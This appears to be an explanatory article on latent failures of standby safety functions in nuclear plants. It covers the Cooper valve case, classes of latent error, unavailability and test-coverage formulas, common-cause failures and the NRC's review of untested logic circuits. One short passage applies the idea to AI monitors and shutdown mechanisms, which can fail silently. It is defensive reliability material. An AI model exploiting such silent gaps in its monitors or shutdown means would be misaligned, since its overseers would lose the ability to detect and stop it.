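# Finding safety functions that failed unnoticed: retrospective audits in nuclear power and AI

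## How a safety function can be missing without anyone noticing

A safety function is a task that prevents or limits harm, such as cooling a reactor core after a pipe break or stopping an AI agent that is doing damage, together with the equipment, software and people that perform it. Many safety functions rely on standby equipment, which can go years without a demand, an occasion when the plant needs the function. If this equipment breaks between demands, everything else keeps working as before, so the failure can go unnoticed. Engineers call this a latent failure. A retrospective audit is a systematic search of past records, designs and test results for periods when a safety function was unavailable. The practice developed mainly in nuclear power, and a case involving two valves in Nebraska shows why the industry needs it.

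### Two valves at Cooper

Workers shut down the single boiling water reactor at Cooper Nuclear Station for refuelling on 24 September 2016. The fullest account of what followed is *Cooper* (Lochbaum, 2017), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The article concerns the residual heat removal system, which can pump cooling water to the reactor core and the containment building. The system has two loops, A and B, each with two pumps, and either loop can do the job alone. Parallel sets of equipment like these are called trains.

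The large pumps heat up as they run, and a pump that moves too little water can overheat and break. Each pump therefore has a small bypass, called the minimum flow line, that carries water away when the main route takes too little. An automatic valve opens the bypass when the flow falls below 2,731 gallons a minute. The line also has a second valve, which workers can move only by hand and which should be open whenever the reactor is operating. The hand valves for Loop A's two pumps are V-58 and V-60.

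On 29 September workers closed both valves for maintenance on the loop. They had finished by 7 October and were instructed to reopen the valves and seal them open with a chain and padlock around each handwheel, but they fitted the chains while the valves were still shut. A second operator, who was there to verify the step independently, missed the mistake and confirmed that the step was complete. Operators declared Loop A fit for service on 20 October, and the plant went back on the grid on 8 November.

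Workers at Cooper had their next chance to catch the error within weeks. They check every sealed valve in the plant each quarter, and between 23 and 29 November they confirmed that V-58 and V-60 had their seals. The chains that should have kept these valves open were intact but were holding them shut. The workers missed this because the procedure required them to check the seals but not the valves' positions, according to the plant's event report, reproduced in the blog post *Junk Plant Cooper Is Mightily Troubled* (2017).

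Workers noticed the problem on the next quarterly round, on 5 February 2017. Operators declared the two pumps inoperable at 7:56 a.m. and returned them to service by 10:41.

The valves had been shut for 129 days, and for 108 of those the operators had believed the loop was fit for service. The usual figure of 89 days counts only from the reconnection to the grid. The repair took less than three hours. A function's exposure time is the period during which it is failed or degraded, including the repair. Cooper's licence allowed the reactor to run for seven days with one loop out.

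Loop A's pumps ran 15 times in those months for routine tests, which are scheduled checks that a standby function still works. The runs were all too short to expose the closed valves. Lochbaum reports that the longest run without the bypass lasted 2 minutes and 18 seconds. Plant staff calculated that a pump would have to run for 32 minutes before it was damaged, and an outside consultant estimated an hour.

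In a real accident, the pumps could have run without flow for long enough to fail. If a large pipe breaks, pressure in the reactor falls fast, the pumps can inject water almost at once, and the bypass matters little. After a small or medium break, pressure falls slowly. The pumps start automatically but can't inject water until pressure drops to about a third of normal, and until then the water can only go through the bypass. With V-58 and V-60 shut, both Loop A pumps could have failed about an hour into the accident. Loop A would therefore probably have worked after a large break but not after some smaller ones.

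Unavailability is the probability that a safety function would not work if needed at a given moment, or the fraction of time during which it would not work. For a slow leak, Loop A's unavailability may have been close to 1 for the whole 89 days, though anyone working from the plant's paperwork would have put it close to 0.

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified two apparent violations, one for exceeding the seven-day limit and one for the inadequate quarterly procedure. They rated both Green, the least serious of the agency's four colours. Lochbaum finds this fair, since the error impaired one loop in some accidents and Loop B was its backup. But when the NRC (2017) announced the inspection, it also reported that operators had done maintenance and testing on Loop B during the same months, and that both loops may have been unavailable for roughly 72 hours. Lochbaum's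 account omits this. Taking Loop B out of service for a few days is routine when Loop A works. If one train has a latent failure, however, routine work on the other can disable the whole function, and the people who schedule the work have no way of knowing.

### Failures that show at once

A standby pump that would fail to start gives no sign of the fault, because a healthy standby pump is not running either. When a cooling pump that runs all day stops, by contrast, the flow drops, temperatures rise, an alarm sounds and somebody goes to look. The function is then missing for about as long as the repair takes.

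A few months after the valve problem, Cooper found another fault much more quickly. Nebraska Public Power District's *Mispositioned Control Room Emergency Filter System Supply Fan Damper* (2018) describes a fault in the system that keeps contaminated air away from the operators. Someone had overtightened a handle, which bent a control arm and left a damper, a flap in the air duct, only partly open. At about 3:21 a.m. on 26 May 2017, operators questioned the air flow and pressure in the control room, which led them to the damper. The fan was delivering 802 cubic feet of air a minute, one per cent below the required 810, and the system was out of compliance for about a day and a half.

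The faults differed in more than visibility, so the two durations are only limited evidence of its effect. Still, the damper fault, though smaller, was easier to find because it affected air that was moving through an occupied room, while the closed valves affected water that would move only in an emergency or for a couple of minutes in a test.

### Classes of latent error

Closed valves are one of several ways to lose a standby function. Lydell (1998), in *Undetected Latent Failures of Safety-Related Systems*, surveyed events in mainly Swedish and American reactors for the Swedish nuclear regulator. Lydell writes mostly about latent errors, the mistakes that cause latent failures. A latent error does its harm later, when it combines with another event to breach a system's defences. Lydell takes this idea from work on human error by Jens Rasmussen in 1984 and James Reason in 1990.

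Lydell's classes, and the ways in which each tends to come to light, are these:

| Class of latent error | What is wrong | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Design, construction or installation error | The equipment could never do the job, or wears out in a way the designer did not foresee | A disturbance in the plant; quality checks; commissioning tests; risk studies |
| Mispositioned equipment | A valve or switch is in the wrong position, often after maintenance or a test | Alarms; inspection rounds; shift handover; a disturbance |
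| Error in the inspection programme | Inspectors look in the wrong place, or with the wrong method | A leak or rupture; a review prompted by experience in service |
| Faulty procedure | Correctly following the written steps gives a poor result | Simulator training; talking through the steps; a disturbance that calls for the procedure |
| Programming error | Control software contains a fault | Verification and validation; odd behaviour of the system |
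| Unanalysed condition | The original safety analysis left out a situation that can occur | A disturbance; risk studies; analysis of the root causes of other events |

Lydell includes discovery by luck for all six classes, usually because something else went wrong first. Deliberate methods also exist for each class, but operators cannot count on having used the right one in time.

Lydell notes that design errors keep turning up in mature plants, although one would expect them to surface while a plant is new. At the LaSalle plant in Illinois, an emergency cooling system depended on a valve whose stem could separate from the discs that block the pipe, so the motor could turn the stem without moving the discs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant*, workers ran the recommended diagnostic test in 2015 and found no problem. By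 April 2016, one plant owner had taken apart 26 valves with the same weakness and found trouble in 24. Workers at LaSalle discovered the separation on 11 February 2017 while filling and venting the system, and the NRC later identified inadequate design control.

The survey focused mainly on mispositioned equipment and found well over 300 such events. They cluster around refuelling outages, when the work is more intense, operators have unfamiliar roles and shift handovers are harder. Tests can also cause them. An NRC list of valve errors includes one at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, where workers closed the discharge valve of an emergency feedwater pump to test another valve. The discharge valve stayed locked shut from 4 August to 21 September 2000.

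A safety function can fail because of a faulty procedure, even when all the equipment is intact. When a steam generator tube ruptured at Palo Verde in Arizona in March 1993, the operators used a diagnostic chart that relied on radiation alarms. The alarms were not active when the operators reached the relevant step, so the chart twice led them away from the right diagnosis, and they took 2 hours and 53 minutes to isolate the ruptured generator.

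The classes also overlap. Lydell treats a mispositioned valve as usually the symptom of another latent error combined with an organisational weakness. Cooper fits this well. An operator's slip left the valves shut, but they would probably have stayed that way for under two months if the November check had covered position. The event report in *Junk Plant Cooper Is Mightily Troubled* gives the operations department's standards as the root cause. It also lists related events, including seals wrongly installed on two other valves in late February 2017, weeks after the discovery.

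### When layers of defence hide each other's failures

Reactor designers use several safeguards because they do not expect any one to be perfect, an approach known as defence-in-depth. Lochbaum sees Cooper as an example of both the virtues and the limits of this approach. The operator and the verifier both missed the closed valves, but a third barrier, the quarterly round, worked at the second attempt.

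Favarò and Saleh (2014) argue in *Observability-in-Depth* that the same approach has a drawback, because the more layers a system has, the harder it can be to see what state it is in. One reason is that a physical barrier between people and a hazard also blocks their view of it. For example, coal miners seal off sections they have finished with, and methane can then build up unseen behind the seal. Twelve miners died in 2006 after this happened at the Sago mine in West Virginia.

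The other reason is that backups are meant to keep a local fault from affecting the whole system, and when they succeed, the fault leaves little or no trace in anything the operators normally watch. Cooper's reactor, for example, made electricity just as well with V-58 and V-60 shut.

Favarò and Saleh apply the concept of observability from control theory. A system is "observable" if one can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs. A latent failure, by definition, has no visible effect on the output in normal operation. In the diagrams that safety engineers use to trace accidents, it sits under an AND gate, meaning the accident progresses only if the latent failure and some second event are both present. Until the second event occurs, the ordinary instruments cannot reveal the latent failure, so somebody has to examine the safeguard itself.

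Their remedy, observability-in-depth, has three parts. Operators should have the means to spot emerging hazards as they develop. They should know the condition of every barrier, especially a degraded or breached one. And they should be able to work out what accident might follow. If *H*(*t*) is the actual level of hazard at time *t* and *Ĥ*(*t*) is the level the operators believe in, the aim is to keep the gap

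Δ*H*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) − *Ĥ*(*t*)

as small as possible, and to close it entirely whenever a barrier fails. "Depth" here means catching a problem early, both in time and in the chain of causes.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were withdrawing a machine after repairing a nozzle in the reactor's lid when the nozzle tipped sideways. They found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin inner lining that was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure was still containing it.

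Favarò and Saleh also apply the idea to Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant whose core partly melted in March 1979. Emergency pumps for the outer cooling circuit had been out of action for two days, apparently without the operators' knowledge. Then a relief valve stuck open while the control room instruments showed it closed, and the operators took about 2 hours and 20 minutes to realise the reactor was losing coolant. Favarò and Saleh argue that missing information about a valve is a specific defect that a designer can fix, so they disagree with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had called the accident "normal", meaning unavoidable in such a complex plant.

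That seems right as far as it goes, though they offer a principle and illustrations and don't measure how much safer a plant becomes by adopting it. Their own example also shows that a check on a barrier can itself fail unnoticed. Three Mile Island had position indicators for valves in the emergency feedwater line, but maintenance tags were hanging over them. At Cooper, the quarterly round in November checked chains and found no problem. Adding checks helps only if they look at the condition that matters.

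AI systems have safeguards with the same weakness. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and raises alerts. A monitor that has stopped working raises no alerts, and neither does a working one when there is nothing to report. A shutdown mechanism is the technical and human means of halting an AI system and its running copies, cancelling its queued work and revoking its access rights. It may go unused for months, and a broken one looks the same as a working one until someone needs it.

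## Calculating how often a hidden failure will be present

Engineers usually estimate the unavailability of standby equipment in advance, from how often it breaks and how often somebody tests it. The calculation is short and shows which assumptions can make an estimate far too low.

### One pump and a monthly test

Suppose a standby pump fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Workers test it every *T* hours, find any failure and repair it at once. Just after a test they know that the pump works. The probability that it has failed *t* hours later is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This probability climbs in a nearly straight line until the next test and then drops back to zero, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. Its average over one interval is

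(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2.

EPRI's *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a guide from the American power industry's research institute, gets the same result without calculus. The chance of a failure in an interval is λ*T*. The failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it happens halfway through, and the pump stays broken for the other half.

If a pump has a failure rate of λ = 0.00001 per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, and is tested every month, so that *T* = 730 hours, then λ*T* is 0.0073 and the average unavailability is about half that, 0.00365. On average, the pump would be unable to start, without anyone knowing, for about 32 hours a year.

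EPRI defends assuming a constant failure rate for complex equipment that gets regular maintenance, even though machines wear out. Such equipment has many parts that wear out on different schedules, and maintenance keeps replacing some of them, so the total rate ends up roughly constant. In airline data from the 1960s, at most 11 per cent of components had a failure rate that depended on age in the long run.

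Some analysts use a different model, in which standby equipment has a fixed probability of failing each time it is called on. EPRI compares the two models using emergency feedwater pumps that failed 6 of 120 six-monthly tests. If failures occur at a constant rate over time, each pump fails 0.1 times a year on average, and its average unavailability is 0.025. If the probability of failure per demand is fixed, the unavailability is 6/120, or 0.05.

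A factor of two between the models is tolerable, because the data are at least that uncertain. A more serious difference is whether frequent testing helps. If the probability per demand is fixed, testing twice as often leaves it at 0.05, and there are no hidden failures for a test to find. EPRI prefers the time-based model for most power plant equipment, because corrosion and contamination continue while a machine stands idle, and starting it only exposes the damage. Some equipment, however, is damaged by starting. For example, oil drains out of an idle diesel engine's cylinders, so each fast start wears the engine.

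### Failures that the test cannot reveal

The figure of 0.00365 is correct only if the monthly test finds every possible failure. Test coverage is the share of possible failures that a given test would reveal. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen measure it as a share of the failure rate. They point out that the failures a test misses can stay hidden for a system's whole life, unless a real demand or a complete overhaul exposes them.

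If coverage is *c* and an overhaul every *L* hours removes whatever the tests have missed, the average unavailability is about

*c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L*/2.

Suppose the monthly test reveals 90 per cent of failures and the rest stay hidden for ten years, or 87,600 hours. The failures it reveals contribute about 0.0033 and the rest about 0.044, for a total of 0.047, which is 13 times the original estimate. The missed failures contribute more because they stay hidden 120 times as long, even though they are only one-ninth as common.

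The same formula shows what various improvements would achieve:

| Arrangement | Tested part | Untested part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly test, 90% coverage, overhaul every ten years | 0.0033 | 0.0438 | 0.0471 |
| Test twice as often | 0.0016 | 0.0438 | 0.0454 |
| Raise coverage to 95% | 0.0035 | 0.0219 | 0.0254 |
| Raise coverage to 99% | 0.0036 | 0.0044 | 0.0080 |
| Overhaul every five years | 0.0033 | 0.0219 | 0.0252 |

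Doubling the number of tests reduces unavailability by less than 4 per cent, while halving the share of failures that the test misses reduces it by almost half. Coverage would have to exceed 99 per cent before the failures the test can detect contributed more to unavailability than those it misses. Unavailability also rises over the ten years, so the average understates it in the later years. By the end of the tenth year, the chance that the pump has a failure no test can reveal is about 8 per cent, even if it has passed every monthly test.

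This assumes the missed tenth is a fixed set of failures that the test can never find. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, instead define coverage as the probability that a test will reveal a fault that is present. If each test has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching any fault, next month's test will probably find whatever this month's missed, and unavailability rises only to about 0.0045.

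In *Nuclear Plant Reliability Analysis* (1978), Karimi, Rasmussen and colleagues used a formula of this second kind to study how often to test an emergency diesel generator. Lowering the chance of detection from 100 to 95 per cent raised the generator's unavailability at the best test interval only from 0.0131 to 0.0142.

Two analysts who both write "90 per cent coverage" can get results that differ tenfold if only one of them gives each test a separate chance of finding the failure. That assumption suits a test that depends on an inspector's alertness, but not one whose design leaves something out, because every repetition leaves out the same thing. Cooper's pumps ran 15 times with their bypass valves shut. If each run had had a separate 90 per cent chance of exposing the problem, the probability of 15 misses in a row would have been one in a quadrillion.

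Some standard calculations leave out coverage. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, note that a widely used formula for two redundant channels assumes that tests reveal every previously undetected dangerous failure. The formula comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems.

### The cost of testing

Shorter intervals reduce λ*T*/2, but many tests take the equipment out of service. If each test does so for *d* hours, the equipment is unavailable for a further fraction *d*/*T* of the time. Leaving coverage aside for a moment, the total is

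λ*T*/2 + *d*/*T*.

The first term grows with *T* and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where its derivative, λ/2 − *d*/*T*², equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*d*/λ).

For the same pump and a two-hour test, the best interval is about 632 hours, or 26 days. Hidden failures and testing then each contribute about 0.0032 to the pump's unavailability. The exact interval matters little near this point, since monthly testing gives a total of 0.0064, compared with the minimum of 0.0063. Weekly testing gives 0.0127, slightly worse than quarterly testing.

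Karimi and colleagues credit this formula to an earlier analyst, Jacobs, and found it adequate when λ*T* is below about 0.1. They stress that testing more often than the optimum only appears cautious. For their diesel generator, which had a failure rate of 0.00003 per hour and took 1.5 hours to test, Jacobs's formula gave a test interval of 13 days. A fuller formula that included repair time gave 14 days.

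Tests can also break the equipment. When Karimi and colleagues assumed that the generator had a 1 per cent chance of failing during each test, its lowest achievable unavailability rose from 0.010 to 0.013. At 5 per cent, the lowest was 0.025, so no test schedule could meet their target of 0.02.

*Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants* describes a case from Mankamo (1993) in which testing caused failures. Every month, technicians at one plant tested the instruments that measure the reactor's neutron flux, which meant opening and closing the drawer that held the electronics. This disturbed the cable connectors, and the resulting faults made up almost half of the effective failures. Unavailability was lowest with a 90-day test interval, but it varied by only about 10 per cent for intervals between one and four months.

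Adding the two terms together treats an hour out of service for a test as equivalent to an hour of hidden failure. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* separates known from unknown unavailability. Operators know that the pump is out during a test and can keep its partner in service, but during a hidden failure they may take the partner out for maintenance, as Cooper's operators did with Loop B. This is a reason to test at somewhat shorter intervals than the formula gives, provided that the tests do little damage.

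Poor test coverage also has almost no effect on the formula for the best interval. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds a constant to the unavailability for defects that tests do not check. In the worked example, this constant is 0.02 and raises the total from about 0.07 to 0.087. It drops out of the derivative used to find the best interval, which is about 716 hours with or without it. Engineers can therefore choose the best interval without reducing the unavailability from unchecked defects, even if they are the largest source.

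### Two trains and the failures they share

Redundancy seems to be the obvious remedy. If two trains fail independently and workers test both at the same time, the probability that both are down *t* hours later is about (λ*t*)². Averaged over the interval, this is

(λ*T*)²/3,

or 0.000018 for two pumps like the one above. That is about 200 times better than a single pump.

When both pumps are tested at the same time, the average probability that both are broken is (λ*T*)²/3. Squaring the single pump's average of λ*T*/2 gives (λ*T*)²/4, which is too low because both pumps are most likely to be broken at the same moment, just before the tests. Testing the second pump halfway between tests of the first separates these moments. Golay gives a factor of 5/24 instead of 1/3 for this schedule, which lowers the unavailability to 0.000011.

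These figures still require the trains to fail independently. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more redundant components from one shared cause, such as a design flaw or the same maintenance error on both. The simplest way to include such failures is the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with its partners. Lundteigen and Rausand treat the shared failures as one imaginary extra component that can disable the whole system by itself. It fails at a rate of βλ, so its contribution is

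βλ*T*/2.

If 5 per cent of failures are shared, they contribute about 0.00018 to the unavailability, ten times as much as independent failures do. The second pump then makes the function about 18 times more reliable instead of 200 times. A third pump would add almost nothing, because it would cut the independent part to about 0.0000001 but leave the shared part at 0.00018. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a system needs two of its three components to work, and 10 per cent of failures are shared. Those shared failures account for about 87 per cent of the unavailability.

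Poor coverage makes this much worse. Suppose the monthly test can detect only 90 per cent of failures in each pump, and the rest stay hidden for ten years. Independent failures now contribute about 0.0026, mainly because both pumps may have a fault that the test cannot reveal. Shared failures contribute 5 per cent of 0.047, or about 0.0024. The total is roughly 0.005, which is more than 250 times the figure for two independent pumps with perfect tests and higher than the original estimate for one pump.

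Real systems combine valves, pumps, generators and controls with different failure rates, so no simple formula gives their best test intervals. Karimi and colleagues had to find them by trial and error with a computer program. The short formulas still help show which kind of failure matters most. In *The Unavailability of Systems Under Periodic Test and Maintenance*, Apostolakis and Chu (1980) derived theirs partly to compare hardware faults, human errors and common causes.

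### Where the numbers come from

An estimate of this kind needs a failure rate, which is hard to measure for equipment that seldom fails. EPRI suggests observing for about six times the average time between failures. That would mean nearly 70 years for the pump in these examples, or seven years for a group of ten. Equipment that fails once per thousand years would need 6,000 years of combined experience. Analysts therefore pool data from many plants, but the wider the range of plants, the less sure they can be that the equipment and its working conditions are alike. Software does not wear out and may not have a failure rate in this sense.

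The formulas also assume perfect repair, meaning that the equipment works whenever a test or repair ends. Golay adds a term for defects that people introduce during testing and repair, and considers human errors typically the most important contributor. Workers can leave equipment disabled after a test, as with the closed valves at Cooper. If this happens to the pump and the next test reveals the mistake, the pump is out for the whole interval instead of half of it. One such mistake in every 300 tests would add 0.0033 to the unavailability. That is nearly as much as all the hardware failures contribute in the original estimate, and more frequent testing would not reduce it.

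Coverage is the hardest number to support, because a plant's own test results contain no evidence about it. If ten of these pumps run for ten years with a true failure rate of 0.00001 per hour, about nine failures will occur. Tests that reveal 90 per cent of failures will find roughly eight, and the other will probably stay hidden. An engineer who estimates the failure rate from test results alone will get about 0.000009 per hour and calculate an unavailability of 0.0033. The true unavailability is 0.047. The engineer's figure is even lower than the 0.00365 that the true rate would give with perfect tests, because each failure the tests miss makes the pumps appear more reliable.

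A retrospective audit can supply the missing evidence because it includes failures found in other ways, such as during a real demand, an overhaul or a design review. If an audit of those ten pumps found one failure that the tests could not have revealed, the estimated rate of such failures would be one in 876,000 pump-hours, which implies an average unavailability of about 0.05 over ten years. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the rate is wide, running from about a twentieth of the estimate to almost five times the estimate, but one such failure is enough to disprove the assumption that the tests reveal everything.

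An audit can also establish what happened to a particular pump. As EPRI points out, λ*T*/2 is only an average, so it cannot be used to track how long equipment has actually been out of action. When nobody knows when a failure began, half the test interval can serve as an estimate of how long it lasted, but the pump may have been broken for an hour or since the last overhaul.

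## Why routine tests miss failures, and how one mistake disables every backup

A system's unavailability can be far above the simple estimate if tests cannot reveal some failures or if redundant trains share a cause of failure. No single plant sees enough of these failures to measure what share of the total either kind makes up. Several countries therefore set up the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange in 1994, which the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency now runs. National regulators and research institutes contribute events in which one cause impaired two or more similar components, such as the pumps of one system, and classify each event with standard codes. Only contributors may see the records, and the published studies leave out plant names and dates, so outsiders cannot check how the analysts classified each case.

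### What the tests left out

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (2022) examines failures that normal tests could not detect because the tests covered too little or did not exist. The project's analysts first selected 71 of about 1,800 events. Some qualified because they had lasted longer than the interval between tests, and others because a faulty procedure had caused them and the plant had responded by changing its procedures or test policy. The analysts also took suggestions from member countries and searched the records for the word "test". They later removed five events in which they judged the testing adequate and seven that arose from mistakes in commissioning the plant, which left 59.

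In 8 of the 59 events (14 per cent), every redundant component had failed completely, compared with about 9 per cent in the whole database. In another 30, every component was impaired but none had failed completely. A fault that no test can reveal has more time to appear on every train, which may partly explain why these events were worse than average.

The analysts sorted the weaknesses they found into four groups. Some events showed more than one weakness, so the group counts add up to more than 59.

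In 16 events, the test was too narrow. An audit at one plant found that its batteries could not supply enough power for certain system tests done while the reactor is running. No routine test had required that much power, and the shortfall had lasted more than 24 years. At another plant, a manufacturer's staff used the wrong grease on a group of motor-operated valves. The valves might have failed in the heat of an accident, but routine tests could not reveal this because they took place at much lower temperatures.

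The largest group, with 33 events, involved poor quality assurance, meaning nobody had made sure that the written steps for tests, repairs or modifications were complete, correct and up to date. For example, workers cleaning a plant's auxiliary feedwater pumps fitted temporary filters to the suction lines. The procedure included a step for installing the filters but none for removing them. The pumps kept passing their periodic tests because the tests used clean, demineralised water, which flowed easily through the filters. In an emergency, the pumps might have had to draw raw water, which would have clogged the filters. All three pumps had the filters, and the same mistake occurred at three reactors on the site.

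In nine events, the problem was how people carried out the test. Technicians at one plant set the steam generators' safety valves to open at too low a pressure because their test equipment had the wrong scaling factor. Rechecking the valves with the same equipment would not have revealed the error. The plant discovered it after buying new equipment that used a different method.

In the remaining group of 18 events, nobody properly confirmed that the equipment was usable after a test, repair or modification. After one test, workers left valves in the wrong position on the line that refills the day tanks, the small tanks that feed the emergency diesel generators. The generators could presumably still have started, but they would have run only until those tanks were empty. The closed valves at Cooper were the same kind of failure.

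In several of the worst cases, the test also used a simulated signal in place of the real condition. At one plant, technicians replaced both transmitters that measured the water level in a tank, but nobody updated the calibration procedure, so neither transmitter could measure the level correctly. Draining the tank would have exposed the error, but the routine test only simulated draining it. Such a test checks the electronics that respond to the signal, but not whether the sensor produces the right signal.

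The same weakness appears among the seven commissioning errors that the analysts removed. At one plant, both level sensors in the containment sump, where water collects after a leak, had been in the wrong place for more than 16 years, and the periodic test only simulated draining the sump. The Nuclear Energy Agency justifies leaving out the commissioning errors partly by saying that routine tests had caught them in time, which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that periodic tests could not have found the sensor fault. The count of 59 is therefore probably a little low.

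### Why procedures account for so many of the events

The analysts traced 34 of the 59 events, or 58 per cent, mainly or entirely to deficient procedures. They traced 18 to design and five to human actions, and found no main cause for the other two.

These figures come from three codes in each record: the apparent cause, the factor that linked the components, and the action the plant took afterwards. Each code was assigned to procedures, design or human actions, and the category with the majority of codes was taken as the root cause.

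This method probably overstates the importance of procedures. Faulty procedures were one of the criteria for selecting events, so the sample contained a high share of them from the start. The third code also describes the plant's response, so if a plant responds to a design fault by rewriting a procedure, which is often cheaper than replacing equipment, that counts towards procedures. The 58 per cent is a fair description of these 59 events, but not an estimate for all the failures that tests cannot detect.

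### Whether more frequent tests would have helped

The Nuclear Energy Agency also reports that inadequate test intervals caused none of the events. Because of how the analysts chose the events, this finding does not show that the interval hardly matters.

Suppose a pump breaks one week after its monthly test and the next test reveals the failure. The pump was out of action for about three weeks without anyone knowing, and weekly tests would have shortened that to a few days at most. But the study mainly included failures that outlasted the test interval, which at least one scheduled test had therefore missed, and events that involved a faulty procedure. The pump failure did not outlast the interval, so it would not have met the first criterion. A search like this is good at finding tests that leave something out, but it will rarely find adequate tests that are run too far apart.

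The study also includes an apparent exception, in which a pilot valve failed to open because a coating had made its actuator stick. The analysts noted that the one-year test interval was too long to catch the problem in time, but they classified the event under the scope of the test. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2025), a later study of the same database, describes batteries that became dirty and developed an electrical fault because the procedures called for too few checks. It also describes check valves that corroded and stuck open because the plant had left them out of its periodic testing programme.

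The finding about intervals still supports a narrow conclusion. If several tests have already missed a failure, as at Cooper, running the same test more often is unlikely to reveal it.

### Circuits that no test had covered

A plant can look for gaps in its tests before anything breaks. The NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), usually called Generic Letter 96-01, asked every American nuclear plant to do this for the circuits that control when safety equipment starts. These circuits apply fixed rules to combinations of signals, such as low pressure or a loss of voltage, and start pumps and generators or shut down the reactor.

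The letter describes a case at Fermi 2, a reactor in Michigan, where technicians tested the circuits in sections that were supposed to overlap. On 15 July 1994, staff reviewing the test procedures found that two of the sections did not. One procedure covered the electrical part of the circuit that started the residual heat removal pumps, and another covered the instruments, but neither covered the conductors that joined the two. Both tests could have kept passing even if a broken conductor had prevented the pumps from starting automatically.

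Routine tests could also miss a failure in one of the parallel paths to a safety function. Several different signals could start an emergency diesel generator at Fermi, but the tests did not try each path separately. If a test activates two paths at once and the generator starts, at least one path works, but the other could have failed years earlier.

Staff at Fermi kept finding more gaps as they widened their search. By November 1994 they had found gaps in the tests of circuits for the reactor protection system, the core spray system, the safety relief valves and the remote shutdown panel. Some tests also allowed equipment to pass while performing outside the limits in the plant's licence.

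The NRC had sent plants five notices about similar problems between 1988 and 1993, and it sent another in March 1995 describing recent cases at Fermi, Cooper and three other sites. It concluded that plants had not done enough in response and issued the generic letter in January 1996.

The letter asked plants to compare the wiring and logic diagrams for three sets of circuits with the test procedures. The first set shuts down the reactor. The second disconnects equipment from the emergency diesel generators and reconnects it in the right order to avoid overloading them. The third starts the other emergency systems. Reviewers had to confirm that the procedures tested every part of each circuit, including relay contacts, switches, interlocks, bypasses and parallel paths, and correct any that fell short. Plants had to finish before restarting from their first refuelling outage that began at least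 a year after the letter. The NRC estimated that the work would average 2,000 hours per response.

This measures test coverage directly, because the drawings list everything in the circuit, and anything on them that doesn't appear in any test procedure is a gap.

Other plants found gaps too. According to an entry in the NRC's document library (NRC, 2020), one utility planned to prepare an event report for each of its reactors, as necessary, and to send monthly updates until its reviews were complete. According to a second entry (NRC, 2020), a plant had reported testing deficiencies and expected to report more by the end of June 1997. One plant later found untested circuits that its first review had missed, and it blamed this partly on poor oversight of the contractor who had done the work.

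According to the NRC, most of the untested circuits in the earlier cases worked when plants tested them properly. Its staff thought the untested portions were probably very small, and they knew of no case in which one of these gaps had left a safety system unavailable during an event that required it. This last point is weaker evidence than the test results, because such events are rare and a circuit could be broken for years before one occurred.

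The agency still considered the gaps important. Risk studies showed that failure of the reactor protection system was a dominant contributor to scenarios that could damage the core. The accident analyses behind each plant's licence also relied on assumptions that held only if the plant complied with its technical specifications, the licence conditions that require these tests. The letter also told plants to test a circuit fully after modifying it, rather than rely on the next routine test to show that the modification worked.

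### One mistake on every train

The 2025 study from the Nuclear Energy Agency looks at mistakes that people made before any accident, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position or miscalibrating an instrument. Its analysts picked out events whose records gave human action, maintenance or a faulty procedure as the cause, and operation, testing or maintenance as the factor linking the components. This produced 397 events out of 1,709, or 23 per cent. Their share was twice as high among the most severe events:

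| Effect on the redundant components | All events | Human error events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failed completely | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| At least two failed completely, but not all | 227 | 53 | 23% |
| One failed completely and others were impaired | 468 | 103 | 22% |
| All were impaired, but none failed completely | 471 | 120 | 25% |
| Several were impaired, none failed completely and at least one still worked | 406 | 57 | 14% |
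| Total | 1,709 | 397 | 23% |

Sixteen per cent of the human error events disabled every component, compared with less than 6 per cent of the other events. Under the analysts' statistical test, the probability of a difference as large as the one in the top row arising by chance is less than one in a billion. The low share in the last row is also statistically significant, but the differences in the middle three rows are not. The pattern was especially strong for motor-operated valves, where human error accounted for eight of the nine complete failures.

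The analysts selected the 397 events by their codes and examined only some of the most severe ones in detail, so a few may not belong. The database also contains only events that affected, or could have affected, more than one component. It leaves out mistakes that affected only one pump and did not threaten the others, so it cannot show how often human errors disable a whole system.

Wear and corrosion rarely cause two machines to fail on the same day, so the first failure can serve as a warning about the second. But a wrong instruction takes effect on each train as soon as somebody carries it out. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* that all the components in a group are subject to the same procedure, often carried out by the same people.

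Suppose a technician has a 1 in 100 chance of slipping when calibrating an instrument, and slips on two trains are independent. The chance of getting both wrong is then 1 in 10,000. But if the procedure itself contains the wrong value, a technician who follows it perfectly will get both wrong every time. The earlier beta factor example assumed that redundant pumps share 5 per cent of their failures. For errors in a common procedure, the share is close to 100 per cent.

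In one case from the study, a reactor had two switches that were supposed to trigger when the water reached a certain level. Somebody miscalculated the signal used to calibrate them, so neither would have triggered at the right level. Separate sensors and wiring don't protect against an error like this, because both switches depend on the same calculation.

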